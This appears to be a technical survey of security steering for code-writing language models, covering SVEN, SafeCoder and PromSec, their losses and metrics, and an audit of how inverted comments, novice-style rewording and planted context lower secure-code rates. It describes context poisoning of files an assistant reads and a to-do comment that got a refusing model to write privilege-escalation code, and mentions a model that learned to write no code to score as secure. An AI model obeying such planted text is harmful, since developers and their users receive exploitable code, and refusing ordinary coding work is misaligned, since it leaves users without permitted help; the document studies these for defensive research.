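# Security steering of code models under adversarial prompts: robustness and defences

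## Security steering of code models and the prompts that work against it

Security steering is any method that shifts the output of a code-writing language model towards programs without vulnerabilities. A very small request is enough to show the need for it. Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that looks up a customer's record by email address. In Python, the central line of that function could take either of these forms:

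```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = %s", (email,))
```

Both lines find the customer when someone types an ordinary address. The first joins the typed text to the command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL, the language many databases use for commands, instead of an address can change what the command does and perhaps read other people's records. Programmers call this flaw SQL injection. The second is a parameterised query, which gives the database the command and the address separately so that the database treats the address only as a value. A steered model (a code model with security steering applied) should write the second form more often than it did before.

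He and Vechev (2023) provided an early statement of the task in *Large Language Models for Code*. They gave a model a request and a property ("secure" or "vulnerable"), and wanted code that had the property and still did what the request asked. One of their test scenarios, a function that unsubscribes an email address from a database, is close to the lookup above. Researchers have since steered models by fine-tuning, learned prefixes, prompt optimisation, decoding constraints and changes to internal activations. Steered models still work from text that other people write, and some of that text may work against the steering. He and Vechev tried small changes of wording on one database scenario and thought their steering signal was probably stronger than the text. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) published what they describe as the first systematic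 adversarial audit of such methods.

### How a model arrives at one line or the other

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole program *x* is the product of these next-token probabilities:

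P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

In the lookup function, the code that follows "email =" determines whether the query is safe. One continuation starts joining strings, which allows injection, and another writes a placeholder, which prevents it. Both usually have some probability, so the same request can produce the safe line on one run and the injectable line on the next. Steering replaces P(x) with P(x | secure), which makes safe continuations more likely but does not rule out vulnerable ones. He and Vechev illustrate the idea with a model whose chance of writing a secure program rises from 60 to 90 per cent.

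The prompt is the text that someone submits to the model. The context is everything the model has available when it writes. In a coding assistant, this can include open files, imported modules, comments, retrieved documentation and the output of other tools. The probability of each next token depends on the whole context, so a comment near the top of a file can change how likely the model is to write a particular database query far below it.

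### Counting secure and working programs

To count security flaws, researchers first name them using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the list has 943 entries.

Two kinds of tool then check the code. A static analyser, such as CodeQL or Bandit, searches a program for insecure patterns without running it. A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For the lookup function, a functional test would enter an ordinary address and a security test a malicious one.

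The security rate is the share of generated programs in which the chosen tool does not detect the relevant vulnerability, so it depends on which programs are counted. He and Vechev drew 25 completions for each scenario and calculated the rate after removing duplicates and programs that did not compile or parse. By this measure, steering raised the security rate of the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model from 59.1 to 92.3 per cent.

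The usual measure of whether code works is pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of *k* generated programs passes all the unit tests. In practice researchers draw a larger number of samples, *n*, count the *p* samples that pass, and estimate the score for each task as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − p, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* samples picked at random all fail. With *k* = 1 the formula reduces to p/n, which matches the situation of a developer who accepts the first suggestion. A high value of *k* answers a different question, namely whether the model can solve the task at all.

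A model can score well on security or functionality alone and still be of little use. For example, a program that does nothing contains no SQL injection vulnerability. The secure-and-functional rate is the share of all expected outputs that both work and lack the vulnerability. In the audit by Tessa and colleagues, 67 prompts with ten samples each gave 670 expected outputs, and refusals and empty answers counted as failures. The choice of measure can change whether a method is judged effective.

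The baseline is the code that unsteered models write when the prompt does not mention security. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, gave 32 models 119 short programming tasks in five languages and ran every program against functional tests and an attack input. For the newest flagship models, released between February and July 2026, the share of single attempts that produced working but insecure code ranged from 13 per cent (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro). In all seven model families, the newest flagship wrote working, secure code more often than the first one did.

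That range depends heavily on the tasks. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from real vulnerabilities, many of which they selected for difficulty. The best of six frontier coding agents produced working and secure code for only 25.1 per cent of the tasks. The type of flaw also matters, and the database lookup is one of the easier cases. Veracode (2026), a company that sells code-scanning tools, reported that models passed 84 per cent of its SQL injection tests but only 13 per cent of its tests for log injection, a flaw that lets an attacker forge entries in a program's log.

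### Two different failures

The injectable lookup is a failure on an innocent request, since the developer wanted a working function and received a vulnerable one. A code model can also fail by supplying harmful software when someone asks for it, such as a program that secretly records keystrokes. Liu and colleagues tested for both failures and needed a separate judge for each. A static analyser checked the code for vulnerabilities, and a second language model checked the responses for help with malicious activity.

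A model should refuse to write the keystroke recorder, but it should answer the request for a database lookup with safer code, because refusing would make the assistant useless. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for security during training, it learned to write no code, since that always counted as secure. They then reserved the full reward on secure-coding tasks for answers that contained code and gave refusals 0.8 of it.

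The second failure can also take different forms. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) separates requests for malicious code from requests for knowledge about it, because a model that will not write a keylogger may still explain how one works. A single refusal rate across both kinds of request is therefore a poor measure of how the model handles either.

Some requests fall between the two failures. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for a function that sends an email and says not to consider security measures. The task is harmless, but the user openly asks for weak code, and their model declined. A teacher who wanted a flawed program for a class might fairly call the refusal unnecessary, while a company whose trainee had copied the instruction from elsewhere would be glad of it.

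The form of a request can also determine which failure it tests. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro directly for code that would let a website's users set their own administrator rights, and it refused. When they put the same request in a to-do comment in a half-finished file, the model completed the code. This is one example, not a measured result, but it shows why a high refusal rate on openly malicious requests is weak evidence that ordinary completions are secure.

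### Three kinds of adversarial prompt

**Instruction overriding** is prompt text that contradicts or cancels the secure behaviour the model has been steered towards. The request to send an email without security measures is a clear case. Cue inversion, a narrower form, reverses a comment that favours security. Tessa and colleagues give the example of "validate inputs" becoming "disable input validation". The programming task and its tests stay the same, so any change in the security of the output comes from the comment.

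**A role-play attack** gives the model or the user a persona in order to change what the model will write. A harmless version might ask the model to complete the customer lookup as a comedy character, a programmer who is always late and skips every check. Careless code fits this persona, which may be enough to make a model that predicts what comes next write it, even though the prompt never forbids the parameterised query. Changes of tone are similar but not quite role-play. Tessa and colleagues reworded the comments in their test files as informal beginner's questions, which suggest an inexperienced user but don't assign anyone a persona.

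**Context poisoning** means planting misleading comments, code or documents in the material an assistant reads before it writes. For the lookup function, an attacker could post a sample file on a programming forum with a comment that recommends building queries by joining strings. A developer who copies the file for some other reason also copies the comment. In machine learning, "poisoning" has an older meaning, which is tampering with training data. Munir and colleagues stress that their attacker touches neither the training data nor the model, and only needs some text to be present when the assistant writes.

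These classes overlap because instruction overriding and role-play describe what a text does, while context poisoning describes how it reaches the model. For example, an inverted comment that a stranger plants in a shared file belongs to two of them. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) groups attacks differently, into manipulation of the prompt, manipulation of meaning and context, and subversion of an agent's workflow and tools.

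### Who controls the text, and who is harmed

The same sentence can be an accident or an attack, depending on who put it there.

A careless developer may weaken a model's code without meaning to, by leaving an old comment about switching off a check, phrasing the request vaguely, or working in a project that already contains insecure code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, measured the effect of existing insecure code on ordinary coding agents. They gave the agents 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The tasks in each pair were identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one version than in the other. The share of secure implementations was on average 35.4 percentage points lower beside the less secure code, with no attacker involved. The harm falls on the developer who ships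 the program and on the people whose data it handles. Since the developer would prefer secure code, a model that ignores the bad cue or points it out does what they want.

A malicious user writes the prompt and wants the bad output, so the harm falls on someone else. Malware harms its targets. It is less clear who is harmed by vulnerable code, because a person who wants an injectable query can write one without the model. Tessa and colleagues, who assume an attacker can query the model but not see inside it, acknowledge that insecure code may not hurt the person who asked for it. They point to the provider, whose promise of secure output turns out to be false, and to everyone further along the supply chain who installs what the user publishes. The malicious user is therefore the central case for malware, but for vulnerable code is mainly a way to test whether a security claim holds under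 pressure.

A third-party attacker plants text in material that the assistant reads, without ever prompting it directly. Munir and colleagues divide the context into a region *D*, which the developer wrote, and a region *U*, which came from outside in imported files, pasted snippets, retrieved examples or the output of other tools. The attacker controls only part of *U*. The victim is a developer who makes an ordinary request in good faith and receives code with a flaw that the attacker chose and may later exploit. One planted text can reach many developers, since a popular software package may have more than 100,000 others depending on it.

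Under this division, a model may follow instructions in *D* but should treat instructions in *U* as information about the file. However, the model receives *D* and *U* as one run of tokens, with no reliable mark of who wrote which part. A comment with an instruction to skip input checks looks the same whether the developer or an attacker wrote it. A steered model could avoid the problem by writing secure code regardless of the comment, but it would also overrule developers who had a good reason for the instruction.

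Experiments usually cover only part of the route from planted text to harm. Munir and colleagues start with the insecure comment already in the context. They count an attack as successful if the resulting code contains any weakness of at least medium severity, whether or not it is the one the comment was meant to cause. Their attack success rate therefore doesn't account for how likely a developer is to pick up the planted text, or how likely a reviewer is to catch the flaw before release.

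## How prefixes, fine-tuning and prompt optimisation push a model towards secure code

Tessa and colleagues audited three methods that act at different points. SVEN, by He and Vechev, puts a short trained sequence before everything the model reads. SafeCoder changes the model's weights, the numbers a network learns in training. PromSec rewrites the request and leaves the model unchanged. All three date from 2023 and 2024, and their designers tested them on models that are now old. Newer methods have outperformed SVEN and SafeCoder on security benchmarks.

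Each method minimises a loss or objective. A method is designed to resist a given kind of prompt only if this loss or objective is computed using prompts of that kind. Otherwise, its resistance depends on how well the training generalises.

### SVEN: a trained prefix in front of a frozen model

For each token, a language model computes vectors called hidden states. Later tokens draw on these through attention, which takes a weighted average over everything that came before. SVEN adds a prefix before the first token. The prefix is a sequence of vectors that have the same shape as hidden states but correspond to no words. Every later token can attend to it, so it affects both how the model processes the prompt and what code it writes. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) introduced the technique, using a very small trained prefix to adapt language models to new tasks without changing the original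 weights.

He and Vechev train two prefixes together, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code, but a user attaches only one. Each prefix adds about 0.1 per cent to the model's parameters. Training took less than three hours even for the largest models, which have more than six billion parameters.

The training data are functions from before and after a security fix on GitHub. He and Vechev took three existing collections of such fixes and inspected them by hand, because many entries were not fixes. One supposed repair of a file-path vulnerability only changed the name of a directory. They kept 803 pairs in Python and C or C++, covering nine CWEs, with about a quarter concerning SQL injection. Training on an unfiltered set nineteen times as large gave worse security and functionality.

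The secure and vulnerable versions of a function are nearly identical. In the customer lookup, only the query line would differ. SVEN therefore gives each token a mask value, m, which is 1 where the fix changed the code and 0 elsewhere. The mask covers only the changed characters in the secure version but the whole changed line in the vulnerable one, because a fix that only adds text leaves no changed characters in the old code.

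Three losses use this mask. Below, *c* is the property of the training program (secure or vulnerable), ¬c is the opposite property, and h stands for the hidden states before token *t*. The masked language modelling loss is

L_LM = − Σ mₜ · log P(xₜ | h, c)

The penalty shrinks as the matching prefix makes the changed tokens more likely. If the secure prefix gives the placeholder in the lookup query a probability of 0.1, the penalty at that token is about 2.30, compared with about 0.11 at a probability of 0.9.

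The contrastive loss compares the two prefixes on the same token:

L_CT = − Σ mₜ · log [ P(xₜ | h, c) / (P(xₜ | h, c) + P(xₜ | h, ¬c)) ]

This penalty is small when the secure prefix makes the placeholder much more likely than the vulnerable prefix does. But it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.09 and 0.01 give the same penalty as 0.9 and 0.1, and a model that hardly ever writes the placeholder could still have a small penalty. He and Vechev therefore keep the language modelling loss, which raises the probability itself.

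The last term covers the code that the fix left alone:

L_KL = Σ (1 − mₜ) · KL( P(x | h, c) ‖ P(x | h) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are identical. Here it compares the steered model's predictions with those of the original model, so training penalises the prefix for any change it makes outside the marked code. This is meant to preserve the model's ability to write working programs.

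The full objective is L_LM + w_CT · L_CT + w_KL · L_KL. For the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model, He and Vechev set the contrast weight w_CT to 4 and the KL weight w_KL to 1.6. A lower KL weight led the model to write fewer working programs, and a higher one weakened the prefix's control over security.

As described earlier, the secure prefix raised the security rate from 59.1 to 92.3 per cent on 18 test scenarios, while the vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8 per cent. Functionality declined slightly, as pass@1 on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with unit tests, fell from 14.0 to 11.7 per cent. HumanEval uses different problems from the security scenarios, so the two results cannot be combined into a rate for code that is both secure and functional. The security gain varied between scenarios, and in one involving memory a program had already released, the security rate fell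 by 11.3 percentage points.

SVEN's objective protects only against the original model's tendency to continue an ordinary file with a vulnerable line. He and Vechev added no comments that argue against the fix. They also list as a limitation that the prefix does not depend on the prompt, so the same vectors precede both a plain request for a database lookup and a request to leave out the security measures.

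### Why a prefix may fade in a long context

The form of attention suggests a further weakness that needs no hostile text. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, write the output of an attention unit with a prefix as a mixture:

output = (1 − α) · (output without the prefix) + (contribution of the prefix)

Here α is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. The shares must add up to one, so attention to the prompt's tokens reduces α. If a prefix has eight vectors and every position receives equal attention, α is 8/108, or about 7 per cent, for a 100-token prompt and about 0.4 per cent for a 2,000-token prompt. Real attention is far from equal, and a trained prefix can attract much more than its proportional share, so these numbers show only the direction of the effect.

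Wang, Chen and colleagues studied general language and reasoning tasks, not code security. Still, He and Vechev trained SVEN on sequences of at most 1,024 tokens, and a coding assistant may read several open files before it writes any code. A planted document could therefore weaken a prefix just by being long.

A prefix is also limited in what it can make a fixed network do. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) illustrates this with coin flips. If a network has learned to predict coins of every possible bias, no prefix alone can make it an optimal predictor for a mixture of two particular coins. Fine-tuning is more flexible because it changes how the network updates its internal state as it processes input.

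Practitioners have largely replaced prefix-tuning with methods such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small matrices that modify the model's weights.

### SafeCoder: security examples inside instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with good answers, so that it does what users ask. He, Vero and colleagues (2024) added security examples to this training with SafeCoder, the method they present in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*. Each example has an instruction and two programs that carry it out, one secure and one vulnerable. One instruction asks for a Python function that generates an RSA encryption key. The secure program makes a 2,048-bit key, and the vulnerable one makes a 1,024-bit key, which is too short to be safe.

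As in SVEN, a mask picks out the tokens that differ. Two losses then pull in opposite directions:

L_sec = − Σ mₜ · log P(secure token | earlier tokens, i)

L_vul = − Σ mₜ · log (1 − P(vulnerable token | earlier tokens, i))

L_sec rewards the model for predicting "2048". L_vul, an unlikelihood loss, penalises it for predicting "1024", and the penalty rises steeply with the probability the model assigns to that token. At a probability of 0.1 the penalty is about 0.11, and at 0.9 it is about 2.30. The unlikelihood loss needs only the model being trained, whereas SVEN's contrastive loss also needs a second, deliberately insecure predictor for comparison.

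SafeCoder keeps the model useful without a KL term by mixing the security examples with a larger set of ordinary instructions and answers. Each training step draws an example from the combined set. The model trains on the whole answer in an ordinary example, but only on the marked tokens in a security example. He and colleagues compared this method with SVEN's losses, which they applied to the model's weights instead of a prefix. With SVEN's losses, changes to the KL weight that improved security tended to reduce functionality, while SafeCoder did well on both.

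Good training pairs were scarce. He et al. searched more than 145 million GitHub commits, and keyword filters left about 150,000. CodeQL could analyse 25,000 of the projects involved and confirmed that 1,211 commits had removed a vulnerability. After balancing and cleaning, 465 examples remained, covering 23 CWEs in six languages. Adding SVEN's 803 pairs brought the full security set to 1,268.

The SafeCoder evaluation covered six models of one to seven billion parameters and 60 scenarios, with 100 programs per scenario. The security rate was the share of programs that CodeQL classified as secure, among those that compiled or parsed. For StarCoder-1B, it was 62.9 per cent after ordinary instruction tuning and 92.1 per cent with SafeCoder. The other five models reached between 89 and 93 per cent with SafeCoder. Removing the masks lowered StarCoder-1B's rate to 79.9 per cent, while removing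 only the unlikelihood loss lowered it to 87.0 per cent.

These averages hide some failures. One scenario, similar to the customer lookup, asks for a Go function that selects items from a database. StarCoder-1B wrote it securely 81 per cent of the time after ordinary tuning, but only 5 per cent of the time after SafeCoder. SafeCoder also did little for types of flaw outside its training data. On these, Mistral-7B improved by almost ten points, two of the other models tested barely changed, and StarCoder-1B fell by four points.

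GPT-4 wrote the instructions for SafeCoder's security examples from the code, and He and colleagues told it to leave out any security-specific features. The examples therefore contain neither "make this safe" nor "skip the checks". This was a sensible way to protect against insecure answers to requests that don't mention security, as most developers' requests don't, but it gives the model no practice at writing secure code against the user's stated wishes.

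### More data and sharper losses

*Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025), SafeCoder's most direct successor, addresses the small supply of real fixes by using language models to write training examples from the official descriptions of 44 CWEs. One version of the pipeline prompts for vulnerable code, checks with two static analysers that it contains the intended flaw, and then prompts for repairs. Of 1,560 vulnerable programs, 475 passed the check, and their repairs gave 856 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code. The other version prompts for secure code directly and produced 15,600 programs. Li and colleagues trained on the pairs with SafeCoder's losses and on the secure programs with ordinary instruction tuning.

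They then compared the models on two benchmarks. CWEBench, which they assembled, has 93 scenarios and uses CodeQL to measure a security rate over all generated programs. CWEval has 119 tasks and tests one answer per task for both function and security, which gives a secure-and-functional rate. The Secure-Instruct row shows the version trained on 15,600 secure programs.

| Training | CodeLlama-7B, CWEBench | CodeLlama-7B, CWEval | Mistral-7B, CWEBench | Mistral-7B, CWEval |
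|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 47.6% | 8.9% | 51.5% | 12.5% |
| SafeCoder | 60.6% | 7.1% | 60.4% | 11.5% |
| Secure-Instruct | 69.8% | 22.9% | 66.4% | 18.3% |

SafeCoder improved both models' security rate on CWEBench, but on CWEval, which tests function and security together, both did slightly worse with SafeCoder than with no tuning. Its original results therefore did not carry over to this kind of test, even with ordinary prompts.

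Li and colleagues also cut the secure-only set to 865 programs, about the size of the paired set. The two versions of Secure-Instruct then performed almost equally well. This seems to conflict with SafeCoder's finding that vulnerable examples help, though the two versions also differed in training method and in the types of flaw they covered.

Other researchers changed the training loss. In *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, Hasan and colleagues (2025) first trained models to describe the possible security problem before writing the code. They then applied localized preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the secure program to the vulnerable one and focuses on the parts of the code that affect security.

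Wang, Das and colleagues (2026) built on this method in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* and found a reason why it may work better than SafeCoder's. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on secure code and another on vulnerable code, then measured the cosine similarity between the two changes in weights, which is 1 if the copies moved in the same direction and −1 if they moved in opposite directions. With SafeCoder-style losses, the similarity was between 0.16 and 0.58 across six models, so much of the training had moved both copies the same way. With localized preference optimisation, it was between −0.73 and 0.03.

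SecVecCoder adds the secure change to the original weights and subtracts a multiple of the vulnerable one. It raised the secure-and-functional rate by 2.1 to 36.0 percentage points over the unsteered models. It still uses SVEN's 803 training pairs, each with a request, a secure answer and a vulnerable answer, so its training data contain no new kind of prompt.

Other methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes code, receives a score, and training adjusts its weights to raise that score. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) assigns rewards to individual tokens and uses SafeCoder as a baseline. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) combine a reward for security with a reward for functional correctness, and give partial credit to programs that at least run. Bandit found no vulnerabilities in their small evaluation, so the result gives little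 evidence of what the security reward contributed.

### PromSec: repair the code, then rewrite the prompt

SVEN and SafeCoder require access to the inside of a model, which companies that sell proprietary models seldom give. Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues (2024), in *PromSec*, work with the prompt alone. They look for the prompt *p* that minimises

α · k(c) + β · d(c, c₀)

where *c* is the code the model writes for *p*, k(c) is the number of weaknesses a static analyser finds in it, and d(c, c₀) measures how far its function departs from that of the starting code c₀. They give the two terms equal weight. No formula links a small change of wording to a change in the number of flaws, so they approach the minimum through a loop:

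1. The language model writes code for the current prompt.
2. A static analyser (Bandit for Python, SpotBugs for Java) counts the weaknesses. If it finds none, the loop ends.
3. Otherwise the system turns the code into a graph, usually one of the order in which its parts can run, and a separate neural network alters the graph to remove weaknesses.
4. The system converts the altered graph back into code.
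5. The language model reads the repaired code and writes a detailed prompt that could have produced it. This becomes the prompt for the next round.

The repair network trains against a second network that learns to distinguish its graphs from real ones. The repair network's loss is meant to favour graphs with fewer weaknesses that stay close to the original. A vulnerable program can have many correct repairs, so Nazzal and colleagues did not train the network to copy a single one. They collected three secure versions of each of 100 programs, and these often differed from one another as much as from the vulnerable original.

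In the main test, on 100 Python programs with GPT-3.5 Turbo, most weaknesses disappeared within 20 rounds. After one round, 32 per cent of the programs were clean, and after two, about 49 per cent were. To check functionality, Nazzal and colleagues ran the old and new versions of 20 programs on the same random inputs. All 20 of PromSec's repairs gave matching outputs, compared with 11 when they instead gave the model the analyser's findings in hand-written prompts.

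PromSec protects against any flaw its static analyser can detect, whichever prompt caused it. This gives it one advantage over SVEN and SafeCoder against overriding text. If a comment leads the model to join strings in the customer lookup, the analyser can still flag the query and trigger another round. However, the analyser misses flaws outside its rules, and because it also ends the loop and supplies the final score, the score misses them too.

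Misleading comments could also influence the step in which PromSec turns code back into a prompt. PromSec rebuilds the repaired program from the original text, so such a comment could survive the repair and end up in the next prompt. When someone uses the finished prompt without the loop, a later instruction can contradict it, as with any ordinary text.

### What the objectives predict about a contradicting prompt

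None of the three objectives contains a prompt that argues against the secure answer. For SafeCoder, the missing piece is easy to write down. If a(i) is the original instruction with "no need to check the input" added, the training would need a term that still rewards the secure program:

L_sec(a(i), secure program)

If the model learns what to write only for *i*, its response to a(i) depends on generalisation. The ordinary examples may even make it less likely to write secure code for a(i), because they train it to do what the user asks.

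In SVEN, a comment that the security fix did not change lies in the unmarked part of the file, as does most of the code after it. The KL term keeps the steered model's predictions there close to the original model's, including any tendency to write more careless code after a careless comment. Training does push the model towards security at the marked line, but the mask exists only during training. When a developer uses the model, the prefix has to produce the right shift from the context alone, without a mask to identify the dangerous line. If the context contains a comment unlike any in the 803 pairs, the training objective does not determine whether the model will write secure code or respond to the comment as the original model would.

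In He and Vechev's illustration, steering raises the chance of secure code from 60 to 90 per cent, which multiplies the odds by six, from 1.5 to 9. If a hostile comment halves the odds and the two effects simply multiply, the steered model writes secure code 82 per cent of the time and the original model 43 per cent. A comment that cut the odds to a sixth would cancel the steering and return the steered model to 60 per cent. On this reasoning, how much overriding text weakens a steered model should depend on how strongly the original model responds to such text.

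Two results suggest that the damage may be smaller. He and Vechev gave the unsteered CodeGen-2.7B the comment "The following code is secure", and it had no useful effect on security. A model that responds so little to a favourable comment may not respond much to an unfavourable one. He and colleagues gave explicit security instructions to four unsteered instruction-tuned models, and security rates rose by only about three to eight points even when the instruction named the exact weakness to avoid. But a model can leave out a security check without being able to write the correct one, so a harmful instruction could have a larger effect than a helpful one. More recent models may also respond more strongly to both kinds of instruction.

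Security training that includes no hostile prompts may still help a model resist them, because training on one set of cases can carry over to another. SVEN's secure prefix raised the security rate on four CWEs absent from its training data from 53.4 to 77.1 per cent, but on 13 others only from 49.1 to 57.3 per cent. The loss function alone does not show how far training will carry over.

A useful test therefore has to run the steered and original models on both the ordinary and the altered prompt. In the calculation above, the steered model falls from 90 to 82 per cent, but its odds of writing secure code are still six times the original model's, so the steering is as effective as before. If it had fallen to 43 per cent, the same as the original model, the comment would have removed the whole benefit. Without the original model's score on the altered prompt, an experimenter could see that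 security had dropped but not how much of the steering's effect remained.

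## Tests of steered models on inverted and reworded prompts

He and Vechev compared the steered and original models on altered prompts for only one scenario, a function that unsubscribes an email address from a database, where the flaw to avoid is SQL injection. They reused 16 variations of the prompt from an earlier test of GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, in which the security of the generated code had varied with the wording.

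Four variations keep the request the same but change its surroundings, for example by naming a well-known programmer as the file's author or adding spelling mistakes. Seven change the comments by rephrasing the request, deleting it, asking for the work to be done securely, or adding a note about a fixed SQL injection flaw. Five change the code, such as by switching to another database library or adding, above the first function, a second one that runs its SQL either safely or unsafely.

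The security rate of the unsteered CodeGen-2.7B fluctuated across these prompts, much as Copilot's had. With the secure prefix, the model's rate was 100 per cent on every variation, and with the vulnerable prefix it never rose above 1.6 per cent.

None of the 16 variations contains a comment in favour of the flaw. The nearest is an unsafe function placed above the request, and SVEN still wrote secure code with the secure prefix. The test of the vulnerable prefix was closer to an instruction override, because two of the comments favour security and SVEN wrote injectable code anyway. This is the reverse of cue inversion, and it is the best evidence in the experiment that a prefix can outweigh a comment. However, SQL injection is also the flaw SVEN had learned best. It makes up about a quarter of the training data, and the secure prefix had already reached 100 per cent or close to it on the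 ordinary SQL injection prompts. With a starting score that high, the test could miss a sizeable push towards insecure code.

### How the audit rewrote its prompts

Tessa and colleagues covered more types of flaw and included comments with arguments for insecure code. They tested the prefixes that SVEN's designers released for three sizes of CodeGen, the SafeCoder version of CodeLlama-7B, and PromSec with GPT-3.5 Turbo. All these models are several generations old. In the first phase of the audit, they changed only the prompt and kept each method's original test set and measure. For SVEN and SafeCoder, that measure is the percentage of valid programs that are secure according to CodeQL.

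GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the altered prompts used to test SVEN and SafeCoder. The changes were cue inversion, a request in the voice of a novice, a file with all but one comment removed, and the same file with the remaining comment turned into a short question.

For cue inversion, GPT-4o was instructed to write new comments that hinted at avoiding the flaw and then replace them with their negation. The altered prompt therefore has more comments than the original, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of what the comments advise from the effect of adding comments. A third version with the new comments left in their favourable form would have separated these effects, but the attack suite for SVEN and SafeCoder doesn't include one.

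The novice-style rewrite also changes more than the tone of the prompt. GPT-4o received the name of the vulnerability and an instruction to write a student's request that would lead a model to introduce it, so the result is a request for weak code in a beginner's voice. The short question is a better test of rewording alone, because the instruction for it mentions no vulnerability.

No prompt in the suite assigns a persona to the model or the user, so the audit does not test role-play attacks. Tessa and colleagues also did not search for the most damaging wording. GPT-4o wrote one version of each altered prompt at temperature zero (temperature controls randomness in sampling). The results therefore estimate the damage from a single attempt. An attacker who could try many wordings and keep the most effective one would probably do more damage.

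### What happened to SVEN and SafeCoder

With the secure prefix, CodeGen-2B (He and Vechev's 2.7-billion-parameter model) had a security rate of 93.7 per cent on the original prompts. Cue inversion lowered the rate to 80.6 per cent. Compared with the original prompts, the novice-style requests lowered it by about 9 percentage points and the short questions by about 2.

SafeCoder started at 89.0 per cent and also ended at 80.6 per cent under inversion. Novice-style requests lowered it to 86.3 per cent, a much smaller drop than SVEN's. It scored 86.8 per cent with the stripped file and 86.4 per cent with the short question. SafeCoder's training includes ordinary instructions and answers, so informal requests may be closer to its training data than to that of CodeGen, which mainly continues files. The audit does not test that explanation.

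In one of the audit's later tasks, the model has to complete a function that reads a login token from a web request. The token is in pickle, a Python format that can run hidden code when a program loads it. With the ordinary prompt, SafeCoder decoded the token, loaded it and then checked its type. With the inverted prompt, which included comments advising against verifying the data's source, it loaded the token in one line with no checks. Both versions are unsafe, because the type check in the first comes after loading, when hidden code could already have run.

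Tessa and colleagues ran each test of SVEN and SafeCoder once with a fixed random seed, reasoning that the released models then give identical output every time. The result is repeatable because the fixed seed repeats the same random draw, so a different seed could give a different rate. He and Vechev repeated each of their earlier experiments with ten seeds and reported 95 per cent confidence intervals.

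A rough margin of error can be estimated in place of the missing intervals. He and Vechev's 18 test scenarios, with 25 samples each, produce at most 450 programs, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of about four percentage points between two security rates. SVEN's losses of 13 and 9 points are well outside that margin, but its 2-point loss on short questions is within it. The audit drew 100 samples per prompt for SafeCoder, so its smaller losses are less likely to be due to chance.

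Sampling is only one source of uncertainty. A 13-point fall in an average over 18 scenarios could mean slightly worse code in every scenario, or a complete collapse in two or three and no change in the rest. A company that uses a steered model for database code would want to know which of these happened.

### A push towards the flaw, or a weaker prefix?

Percentage points are a poor way to compare these losses, because a rate near 100 per cent has less room to move. Log-odds avoid the problem. For a security rate *p*,

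log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The log-odds of secure code are zero when the rate of secure code, *p*, is 50 per cent, and grow without limit as *p* approaches 100 per cent. A comment that divides the odds of secure code by a fixed number subtracts a fixed amount from the log-odds, whatever the starting rate.

For SVEN on CodeGen-2B, the calculation is:

- original prompts: ln(0.937 / 0.063) = 2.70
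- inverted prompts: ln(0.806 / 0.194) = 1.42
- change: −1.28

SVEN's odds of producing secure code fell from about 15 to 1 to about 4 to 1 under inversion. SafeCoder's log-odds fell from 2.09 to 1.42, a drop of 0.67, which roughly halves the odds. SVEN's drop in log-odds was almost twice as large. However, the two methods ran on different base models and test scenarios, so this comparison does not establish that fine-tuning is more robust than a prefix. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that methods in this field use such different datasets and analysers that nobody can fairly compare their reported gains.

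Measuring the effect in log-odds also helps to reconcile the audit with SVEN's perfect score on the altered database prompts. If a model writes secure code 99.9 per cent of the time, a change of −1.28 in log-odds lowers the rate only to 99.6 per cent. With 25 samples per prompt, most runs would still produce no insecure programs.

With the vulnerable prefix, adding a comment that argued against security raised the share of secure code from 35.2 to 46.3 per cent, a change of +0.46 in log-odds. The obvious explanation for the fall, that the model partly obeys the comment, does not account for this rise. If the comment simply added a push of −1.28 towards the flaw, the share of secure code with the vulnerable prefix should have fallen to about 13 per cent.

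The alternative is that the added comments weaken either prefix, so that the model moves back towards its unsteered behaviour from both directions. The audit's results for all three sizes of CodeGen allow a comparison. The last column below gives the distance in log-odds between the two prefixes, which measures how strongly the choice of prefix affects the output.

| Model | Secure prefix, original → inverted | Change in log-odds | Vulnerable prefix, original → inverted | Change in log-odds | Distance between prefixes |
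|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 87.8% → 77.2% | −0.75 | 36.9% → 41.9% | +0.21 | 2.51 → 1.55 |
| CodeGen-2B | 93.7% → 80.6% | −1.28 | 35.2% → 46.3% | +0.46 | 3.31 → 1.57 |
| CodeGen-6B | 88.6% → 84.8% | −0.33 | 42.4% → 57.2% | +0.60 | 2.36 → 1.43 |

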